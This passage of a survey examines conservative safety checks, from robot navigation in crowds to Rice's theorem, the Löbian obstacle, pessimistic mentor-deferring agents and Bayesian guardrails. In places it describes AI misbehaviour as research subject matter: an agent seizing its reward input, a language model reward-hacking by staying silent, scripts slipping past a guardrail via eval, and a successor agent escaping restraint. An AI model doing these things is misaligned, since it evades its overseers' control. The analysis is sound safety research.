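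The model does not verify that a path is safe in every case, so the robot can move but has no worst-case guarantee of safety. In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) also object that a hand-written distance factor may produce paths that people find unnatural, so they learned the interaction from recordings of pedestrians. But recordings of people avoiding one another may not show how people treat a robot.

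### Tests in a cafeteria

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported 488 runs of a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m through customers who were not following a script, though signs at the door warned them about the robot. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

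A planner that predicted each person separately was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The cooperative model, which accounted for people's reactions, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also predicted which food stations people were heading for was unsafe in 19% of 108. The non-cooperative planner had food-station predictions too, yet it was unsafe more than twice as often as the cooperative model without them. This supports the claim that modelling people's reactions matters more than predicting individuals well, but the predictors were all imperfect, so the results don't show how a perfect one would perform.

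When the non-cooperative planner found no safe way through the crowd, it tried to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. It seldom failed by standing still, but a simpler reactive planner did. The reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe and had no unsafe runs, but it stopped moving forward above 0.55 people per square metre. Because it could not steer around anyone, it probably froze sooner than a more flexible cautious planner would have.

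The cooperative planners also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder. Human operators driving the robot by remote control had no unsafe runs and did better than every automatic planner at all densities.

The operator may have helped the robot, since he or she had to stay within a few metres of it and probably influenced the crowd. People also have to notice a robot before they can make room for it. In its original form, with a camera and a laptop on top, the robot was "nearly invisible" to customers in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. Trautman and colleagues then gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

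### How far people cooperate with robots

Later work mostly confirms that freezing depends on density, but gives less support to the idea that people will share the work of avoiding collisions. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reduced freezing by more than 80% without assuming cooperation. The robot predicts which pedestrians are about to close off its path, marks out the area where it could get stuck and turns away early. Turning away early works for the same reason that a backup controller must take over while the system is still inside the viability kernel. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues designed the method for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and agree that freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

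Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, found that a robot navigated no better with a state-of-the-art motion predictor than when it assumed that everyone would keep walking at their current velocity.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested cooperation more directly. They analysed results from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks at tables in a square space 3.5 m across, while a robot moved among the tables at up to 0.3 m/s. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot. One ignored people, one treated them as stationary, one treated them as moving at constant velocity, and two used models based on the assumption that people cooperate.

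More accurate predictions did not make the teams more productive. Teams were less productive with either cooperative model than with the robot that ignored people. Stratton and colleagues also measured how much each side changed course to avoid a future collision, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative values mean moving towards a collision. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and people scored 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and people scored −0.041, so on average people there did not cooperate.

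The Michigan robot weighed about 25 kg and the one in Toulouse about 227 kg. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller one easier to ignore, but the groups also differed in other ways, including age.

These results count against models that assume people and robots share the effort equally, but they don't show that a robot should ignore people. The robot that ignored them moved slowly enough for participants to work around it, and they reported more discomfort with it than with one of the cooperative models. That cooperative model, which had learned from recordings that include uncooperative behaviour, performed better than the one that assumed equal effort. The study involved only two people at a time and a controller that penalized closeness without forbidding it, so it provides little evidence about when a strict planner would freeze in a dense crowd.

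Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, simulated much denser crowds, with 11 to 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m square. They compared a policy learned by trial and error with ORCA, a standard geometric method that assumes each party will do its share to avoid collisions. ORCA received everyone's true position and velocity. As the crowd grew from 1.22 to 2.33 people per square metre, the share of runs in which ORCA reached the goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and ORCA froze more often. Assuming that others will cooperate is therefore not enough to prevent freezing.

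The learned policy's success rate fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%, and the robot was stationary less than 1% of the time. Part of the gain came from reducing the training penalty for getting close to people as more of them surrounded the robot. Without that adjustment, the policy succeeded in 80.4% of runs in the densest crowd. It reached its goal in more than 99% of all runs, so most of its failures were collisions. The robot avoided freezing but still risked hitting someone. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed rules that real people may not follow.

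Stopping can cause trouble too. *Walking with Robots* (2026) analyses video of a cleaning robot that halted among arriving passengers at an airport gate. The passengers could not tell whether it was yielding or about to move. When they began to walk around it, it started moving again, and a mother and child had to hurry past. Stopped robots and vehicles can also block people's way, as robotaxis did when they stalled in December 2025.

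Some recent planners adjust their caution to how accurately they have been predicting people's movements. In one test in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), a person circled the robot. The robot's predictor had not fully anticipated this motion, so the robot allowed for a large region of possible positions. Once the person stood still, the region shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. The smaller region frees space that a fixed worst-case region would block, but it leaves the robot less room if the person suddenly moves.

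*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its error bounds in a similar way, aiming for them to hold a set share of the time over the long run. Its planner drafts a path under softened constraints, so that there is always a draft to check, then checks both the path and a contingency manoeuvre against the full bounds before the robot moves. In a dense enough crowd, every draft may fail these checks.

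## Why a sound checker must forbid some safe actions

A robot's planner may reject a path that is safe. Better predictions and better methods of proof would prevent many of these mistakes, but the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no improvement can prevent all of them in checkers that judge computer programs. His proof matters for AI agents because many of their actions are programs. An agent that looks after a server, for instance, works mostly by writing and running scripts.

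### Soundness and completeness

A sound checker approves only safe actions, while a complete checker approves every safe action and so never raises a false alarm. Completeness alone is as easy to achieve as soundness alone, since a checker that approves everything is complete.

Software researchers use "sound" in two ways, which causes some confusion. Smaragdakis (2016) explained in a talk that those who test programs by running them usually call a tool sound if it warns only of real bugs. Those who analyse code without running it call a tool sound if it catches every bug, which is the meaning that fits a safety check.

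Bertrand Meyer argues in Communications of the ACM that if toolmakers must give up either soundness or completeness, they should generally give up completeness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error. This is convincing for a tool that reports to a programmer, who can check a warning and dismiss it. When a checker controls an agent, however, each false alarm blocks a safe action, and enough of them leave the agent with only its baseline action.

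### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about what programs do rather than how their code is written. For example, some programs never delete the user's backups and others do, so the theorem implies that no checker can finish and correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes them.

To see why, suppose that a checker C always finishes and either approves or rejects. A programmer can then write a program D that does the following (a standard technique lets a program obtain its own code):

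1. Run C on D's own code.
2. If C approves, delete the backups.
3. If C rejects, stop.

If C approved D, D would delete the backups, and C would not be sound. A sound C must therefore reject D. But when C rejects D, D stops, so C has rejected a safe program.

Giving C more time doesn't help. If C never reached a verdict, D would wait forever and the backups would survive, so D would be safe but unapproved. Adding D to a list of exceptions doesn't help either, because the amended checker is a new program, and a programmer can write a new D that defeats it. A sound checker that always finishes must therefore reject infinitely many safe programs, because if it rejected only finitely many, a list of exceptions could cover them all and make the checker complete.

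### What the theorem leaves open

An agent with such a checker may still have permissible actions. The checker could reject a million safe scripts and still approve one that completes the task. Nobody needs an agent to run D, and the theorem doesn't show how often a good checker would reject a useful script.

Designers can also avoid the problem by restricting what the agent may write. If the agent can use only commands from a short list, and none of them can delete anything, a checker can establish that the backups are safe just by reading the script. Developers use similar restrictions to stop attackers from hijacking agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes more generally that developers have many techniques for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical functions.

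Exact checking is also possible when a system has a limited number of states. On the short track with five positions, the backward passes identified exactly the safe actions. Any excess caution there came from assuming pushes that were too strong, not from the checking.

Type systems are checkers built into programming languages that reject code that might misuse its data, and sound ones also reject some correct programs. For example, a program that prints a customer's address might crash if the address is missing. A simple sound checker rejects every use of a value that might be missing, even where the code has just tested that it is there. *Who doesn't want unsound type systems?* (2018) recounts how unsound type systems became popular by accepting many more correct programs. The designers of the languages Kotlin and Ceylon later managed to accept some of these programs while keeping soundness,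 by better analyzing the order in which code runs.

### How software analysts gave up full soundness

Designers of tools that analyse large existing programs can't choose the language those programs are written in, and most have given up full soundness. In *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote that every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs was deliberately unsound.

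One reason is JavaScript's eval command, which runs a piece of text as code. The program may build that text as it runs, so an analyser often can't determine it in advance. A sound analyser must then allow for the text doing anything, so it can rule out almost nothing about the rest of the program. Many analysers therefore treat eval as doing nothing unless they can determine the text in advance. Java has a similar feature that loads a component by name, and Smaragdakis warns that such features can make more than half of a program impossible to analyse.

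Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it covers all possible behaviours of most language features but ignores a few specific features that experts know about. In effect, its designers leave some possible behaviours out of the worst case because including them would make the tool useless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did much the same when they assumed a limit on how hard the car in front might brake.

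Drivers rarely brake harder than a well-chosen limit, but very few large JavaScript programs avoid eval entirely, so the soundy assumption is often false. Livshits and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which features they ignore and to measure how much this affects their results. When they asked experts how often C and C++ programs use "dangerous" features, nobody could point to a reliable survey.

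"In Defense of Soundiness" argues that soundiness is acceptable because many uses of analysis can tolerate missed errors. Its examples include bug finders and code-completion tools, which it contrasts with program verifiers. A bug finder that misses one bug in ten is still useful. The argument is much weaker for a guardrail that decides whether an agent may do something irreversible. If the guardrail assumes that eval does nothing, any command inside eval will get past it, whether or not the agent means to evade the check.

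Some fields require full soundness. DO-333, a standard for aircraft software quoted in Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, counts an analysis as formal only if it never reports a false property as true. The standard also requires formal models to have an unambiguous, mathematically defined meaning, which rules out much of what makes ordinary programs hard to analyse.

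### An agent that cannot approve its own equal

A stricter version of the problem arises when an agent has to check its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They developed the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was interested in AI systems that improve themselves. The first such system would have to reason reliably about its future versions, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a later paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

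Suppose an agent takes an action b only if it can prove that b is safe, using a set of axioms and rules T. It now considers building a successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule. The successor may be more capable, so the agent can't list its future actions and check each one. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the agent must prove, for every action b,

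□Safe(b) → Safe(b).

The formula only states that T can be relied on. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. An agent that could prove the formula for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including wiping the server's disks. If T is consistent and can prove that even one action is unsafe, the agent can't prove the formula for that action. It then has to reject the successor, even if the successor is exactly as safe as the agent itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

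The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the world, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve one using T₂, which can approve one using T₁, which can approve one using T₀. The agent using T₀ can't approve any successor that reasons as strongly as it does, and starting with a longer sequence only postpones this.

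Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the loss of strength, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Another option is to leave the decision to people who already rely on the agent's reasoning. They accept that whatever T proves is true, so they can approve a successor that the agent can't. But they are assuming without proof that T is reliable, and the agent cannot consistently assume this about its own reasoning.

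A third approach drops the demand for proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The paper proves that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

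In the first version of the proof, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one enormous calculation. This version assumes only that results depend on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision. In the second version, the agent makes its choices one at a time, and the proof also assumes that these choices never lock each other into a poor overall plan. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and present all their results as sketches. Even so, Demski wrote in a comment on *seeking collaborators* that probabilistic results looked strong enough to make the approach based on Löb's theorem uninteresting.

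These results are about stability, which is different from safety because an agent with harmful goals might also see no reason to change itself. An agent that maximizes expected utility may accept some chance of disaster, whereas the original agent would act only on proof.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the broader claim that a checker may be able to certify a self-modifying system at one moment, but no algorithm can ensure that the certification remains valid as the system changes itself. A second AI system acting as supervisor would not help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would also need supervision. As with Rice's theorem, the result concerns every possible change, so developers could still allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones.

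### Whether a trusted system can match its users

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use the same kind of argument to compare AI systems with the people who rely on them. Their system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. They define three properties:

- The system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
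- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three. The simplest version of the proof uses a program that queries the system on whether the program itself will eventually halt. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it halts at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would be wrong. The program therefore halts, and anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove this in a few lines. The system itself can't answer yes, so it is not an AGI by their definition.

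The proof combines the reasoning behind Rice's theorem with the assumption that the system is safe. Without that assumption, people couldn't prove that the program halts. Their advantage comes from this extra premise rather than from better reasoning, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. A second AI system that trusted the first could solve the problem just as easily, but it couldn't solve the same problem for a similar program written about itself.

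Some of these results apply to finite problems, which a checker can in principle solve exactly. One such problem is deciding whether any route connects two points in a network. For any size T, one can construct a network of about that size on which a safe, trusted system must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps, even though a proof of fixed length shows that no route exists. A checker can easily go through five positions on a track one by one, but a program with 100 yes-or-no variables can have about 10³⁰ states, which is too many to check that way.

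The obvious objection is that the definitions are too strict. A system could solve every problem anyone cares about and still not qualify as an AGI because it fails to solve one puzzle about itself. The definition of safety is equally strict, since a single wrong answer in a billion would violate it. It also covers only the system's claims, which leaves out most of what people mean by a safe AI system. The published version has the more modest title *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* and replaces "safe" with "accurate". In both versions, Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser definitions could be compatible with one another and still be useful.

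They also show that one natural way of loosening the standard doesn't work. Suppose a system that always finishes may answer "halts" with some probability p, as long as the program's real chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. A program can run the system on itself many times to estimate p, then loop forever if the estimate is above one half and halt if it is below. Any p above zero then differs from the program's real chance of halting by more than 0.25, so the system must always abstain, even though the program then halts with a probability of at least 99%.

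Retraining the system to handle a particular puzzle only produces a new system with a new puzzle. But Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that once AI systems have general-purpose abilities, it may become plausible for a program to call the system that is judging it. An agent might well write a script that asks an AI model for advice, then submit the script to a guardrail built on the same model. Designers could rule out this construction by keeping the guardrail separate and preventing scripts from calling it, but the ordinary difficulties of analysing the script would remain.

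## Learning agents that plan for the worst plausible world

So far, designers have chosen the worst-case set by hand, for example by assuming a limit on how hard a disturbance can push or a car can brake. A learning agent can instead build the set from its own evidence. It starts with many hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a probability, and updates it as it observes more. The worst-case set consists of the hypotheses that are still plausible. The designers only have to decide how implausible a hypothesis must be before the agent may ignore it.

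### Ranking worlds by their probability

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. Each of its hypotheses is a world-model, which predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's action and everything that has happened so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule. The result is the model's posterior weight.
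2. It ranks the models from the most to the least probable.
3. It takes models from the top of the list until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β.
4. For each policy it could follow, it works out the expected future reward in each of these models and keeps the lowest figure.
5. It follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

In symbols, the agent follows

argmax over π, min over ν in M_β, of V_ν(π),

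where M_β is the set of models from step 3 and V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in model ν. The number β is the agent's pessimism level, so an agent with β = 0.95 is 95% pessimistic.

Suppose the agent that looks after the server gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.90, the faulty-software world 0.09 and the intruder world 0.01. A loss of 10 out of 100 becomes a value of 0.90. With β = 0.95, the agent ignores the intruder world because the first two worlds together cover 0.99. The worst-case values are then 0.90 for patching, 0.70 for restarting and 0.50 for doing nothing, so the agent installs the patch. With β = 0.995, it has to include the intruder world. The values fall to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 respectively, so the agent does nothing.

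Cohen and Hutter suggest a rule of thumb that fits this example. If a reasonable observer could be Y% confident of some regularity in the world, an agent less than Y% pessimistic should act on it. The patch works well in worlds with a combined probability of 99%, which is enough for the first agent but not the second.

Evidence can change the second agent's decision without any change to β. Suppose the agent reads the server's logs and finds no trace of an intruder, and that clean logs are a tenth as likely with an intruder present as without one. The probability of the intruder world drops to about 0.1%. The other two worlds now account for about 99.9% of the probability, so the agent installs the patch.

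The result also depends on how finely the hypotheses divide the possibilities. If the ordinary world were split into 100 slightly different models with a probability of 0.009 each, the intruder world would rank above each of them. Even the agent with β = 0.95 would then have to plan for the intruder, although it would still assign an intruder a total probability of 1%.

With β close to 1, the agent behaves much like an older method that maximises the worst possible return. Gaskett found in experiments from 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good, according to a survey by García and Fernández that Cohen and Hutter cite. Gaskett instead assumed that at each future step the agent has some probability of taking the worst action rather than the best. An agent that values its options this way keeps away from cliff edges, where one bad step is fatal, but can still cross open ground.

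### When every worst case is zero

Like a robust controller with no limit to meet, this agent always has a best policy, but it can still reach a state where its worst-case values don't help it choose an action. In the server example, this would happen if the intruder caused total damage whatever the agent did, because all three actions would then have a worst-case value of 0.

Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. Whenever it holds, the agent must let a mentor (a person or a policy already known to be safe) choose the action. The rule applies only when the worst-case value is exactly zero. In the original example, the most pessimistic agent has worst-case values of 0.05 to 0.10, so the condition does not hold, even though the agent's situation is almost as hopeless.

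A second rule covers many of these cases. The agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the server example, most draws give the ordinary world, where a mentor who installs the patch does far better than 0.10, so the agent has a good chance of deferring.

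The proofs assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, although the agent may always consider a reward of zero possible. Cohen and Hutter show that, under this assumption, the zero condition arises only finitely many times.

### Why the agent leaves new things to its mentor

The paper's main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, perhaps the deletion of the only backup. One of the agent's hypotheses matches the true world exactly until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Before E, this hypothesis and the true one assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio between their weights does not change.

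If β is high enough, the doomsday model therefore stays in the worst-case set. Any action that would trigger E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another action or defers. Let q be the doomsday model's weight at the start. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/q,

the agent never makes E happen for the first time. The mentor still might.

The guarantee holds without anyone having to describe or even recognise E, which is its main attraction. It assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, that these hypotheses also include every world-model a computer can run within chosen limits on time and memory, and that checking whether E has happened fits within similar limits. The guarantee prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor never causes it.

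The pessimism level it requires can be extreme. If the doomsday model starts with a weight of one in a million, 99% assurance requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would raise the doomsday model's weight along with the true world's. This removes most of the penalty for not knowing the world at the start, but the doomsday model stays less probable than the true world by a fixed factor, which depends on how complicated E is to specify.

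The argument also applies to harmless events. Installing the first update from a new supplier is as unprecedented as deleting the only backup, and a doomsday model exists for each. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves both to the mentor. If the mentor installs the update and the rewards continue, this refutes the doomsday model for updates, and the agent can then consider installing such updates itself. Cohen and Hutter conclude that, with high probability, such an agent never finds it useful to cause any unprecedented event of the kind their theorem covers.

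Cohen and Hutter hope this caution would also stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward into a computer. The agent's evidence fits two possibilities equally well. Reward might track the operator's satisfaction, or it might be whatever number someone types. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect little reward from doing so, because an operator who has lost control of the keyboard would hardly be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and don't consider the matter settled.

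### How well a pessimistic agent performs

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, even an agent this pessimistic earns an expected reward that approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while its probability of deferring falls to zero. Its pessimism therefore does not leave it permanently idle. The result requires that the agent's hypotheses include both the true world and the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards stay above their minimum.

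The proof relies on models losing weight when they keep making wrong predictions. Eventually, every model in the worst-case set accurately predicts the results of the agent's usual behaviour and of whatever the agent has repeatedly seen the mentor do, so the worst-case value of those policies is close to their true value. The models may still disagree about things nobody has tried, so the agent can perform well using familiar behaviour and keep avoiding everything else.

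The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, at any level of pessimism.

The argument that the agent would outperform people in complex environments is only informal. Cohen and Hutter suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those people have observed, and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit them. But at β = 0.99, the safety bound guarantees nothing unless the doomsday model starts with a weight above 1%. Unless the catastrophe is exceptionally simple to specify, the argument for usefulness and the safety guarantee therefore apply to very different levels of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter also do not prove how quickly the agent catches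 up with its mentor, and they have no practical algorithm for a large set of hypotheses.

### A guardrail based on the most cautious plausible theory

The same idea can serve as a guardrail for a separate agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. The correct member may lose a vote on whether an action is dangerous, so the committee instead adopts its most worried member's estimate, which the true risk can't exceed.

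In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a way to keep far-fetched ones from blocking every action. Bengio and colleagues propose two. In the simpler one, the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the risk of harm it predicts for the action, then uses the risk estimate of the theory with the highest product. They prove that, with enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, provided the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution, the theories are all distinct and the true theory starts with a probability above zero.

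An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The second version allows for this. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true risk.

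The server example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table treats each loss as a percentage chance of harm.

| Action | Average over all three worlds | Highest product | α = 0.05 | α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.85% | 95% | 10% | 95% |
| Restart | 21.6% | 20% | 30% | 92% |
| Do nothing | 50.4% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

With a limit of 50%, the four rules allow four different sets of actions. Averaging allows patching and restarting. The second version allows every action at α = 0.05, where it leaves out the intruder, and none at α = 0.005.

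The simpler version behaves most oddly, because it blocks the patch and allows the other two actions. The patch is harmless in the ordinary world, so that world's product is zero and the intruder world has the highest product by a small margin. Restarting does some damage in the ordinary world, so that world has the highest product, and the guardrail uses its low estimate. The guardrail therefore blocks the patch, which is on average less than a tenth as risky as restarting. This does not contradict the proof, which applies only after enough data has arrived, but a guardrail also has to work before then.

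The second version's guarantee also has a strict condition. For it to hold with 95% confidence when the intruder is real, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. At that setting, the guardrail forbids all three actions.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm either has or lacks each of ten features. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. The agent sees the arms' features but has to learn the hidden list from its rewards, which vary randomly around that average. It begins by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

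The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which Bengio and colleagues set at about the average reward they expected from the best arm. Pulling an arm with that average reward therefore causes an explosion about half the time. They chose this design to imitate situations where an AI system's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts 25 steps unless the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects all ten arms. They ran 10,000 episodes and varied α and the maximum risk the guardrail allowed.

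With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and the machine often exploded. Accepting more risk raised the agent's reward at first, but at the highest accepted risk, explosions ended so many episodes early that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. Accepting more risk did not help much in this case, because the theory that predicted the most danger usually overestimated it. The simpler version was similarly cautious.

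Intermediate settings performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. They were sometimes worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both, so the cautious bound showed no clear advantage there. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory could not prevent explosions when the accepted risk was 10% per step. If every action carried that risk, the machine would explode in about 93% of 25-step episodes.

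The proof covers only strict settings of α. Each hidden list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and it disappears above about 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimate was still at least as high as the true risk far more often than the proof requires, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

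Bengio and colleagues list bounding overcaution as the first of six open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. More experience won't necessarily eliminate them, especially if the guardrail never lets the agent try the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in the earlier design. Other open problems include finding the most cautious theory quickly while the system is running and preventing the agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

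### Pessimism about what a person would do

When developers train a language model to earn rewards, they often keep it close to a trusted "base policy" by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how strongly the model's behaviour departs from that policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may fail if the base policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor can't rule out actions that the person would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can make those actions more likely.

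In one experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It learned this while departing only modestly from the base policy. A separate language model compared the original model's conversations with those of the version allowed to depart furthest, and judged the original's better about 89% of the time.

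Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts that an administrator would patch a server with probability 0.7 and restart it with probability 0.3, while another predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The pessimistic policy gives patching 0.2 and restarting 0.3, and assigns the remaining 0.5 to asking for help. If one model predicts a patch with probability 1 and the other predicts a restart with probability 1, both actions get a probability of zero.

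In that case no way of acting satisfies the constraint, however large the permitted departure, so Cohen and colleagues let the agent refuse to choose. They don't yet have a practical version. Developers might approximate the plausible models with a small group of trained ones, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible unless there is good reason to think the group covers every important possibility.

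### Pessimism through an imagined loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case calculation with an ordinary average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever the best average value it can find drops to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.

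If the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L forever, its value is at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which falls to −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to hand over control, and with L = 999, a 0.2% chance is enough. If the intruder on the server, with its probability of 1%, meant permanent disaster whatever the agent did, an agent with L = 99 could still act, but one with L = 999 would hand over. L therefore does the same job as β, and the mentor's takeover corresponds to the zero condition.

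The guarantee is simpler than the one from 2020. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast the agent catches up with its best mentor, which the 2020 paper could not. The main terms of that bound grow with the square of L, so protecting against an event one bit more complex makes the performance guarantee about four times weaker.

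A single demonstration may not be enough to make a new action available. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum for some event, the formula implies that mentors must cause the event at least 36 times before the agent may cause it. This applies to good events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that some benign actions are unavailable to the agent, including any that would achieve an outcome beyond its mentors' skill. More capable or adventurous mentors might help, if they could first be shown to be safe.

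No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say only experiments can show whether the tradeoff between performance and safety is acceptable in real tasks. They also note that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop it.

### From cautious theories to honest predictions

Bengio's more recent work aims at a practical guardrail called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it to estimate the probability that another system's action will cause harm, and to block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. The estimates become unreliable when a question is based on a premise to which the guardrail assigns a probability near zero. Under the proposal, the guardrail could reject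 such questions, especially if harm could result. This is a sensible precaution, but it could block safe actions in real situations to which the guardrail had wrongly assigned a probability near zero.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version. Its guardrail uses a single prediction that approximates an average over all theories, with safety margins for error, and no longer searches for the most cautious plausible theory. It also compares the predicted risk of answering with the predicted risk of withholding the answer, and withholds the answer if answering is riskier by more than a set amount. Withholding can trigger a safe fallback. As a result, a remote possibility that is equally bad whether or not the system answers no longer blocks every answer.

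The central theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because such a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors and training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. They exclude harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether even a perfect reasoner could recognise the relevant hazards from the available data. The theorem sets no limit on how often the guardrail withholds harmless answers, so the open problem from 2024 remains.

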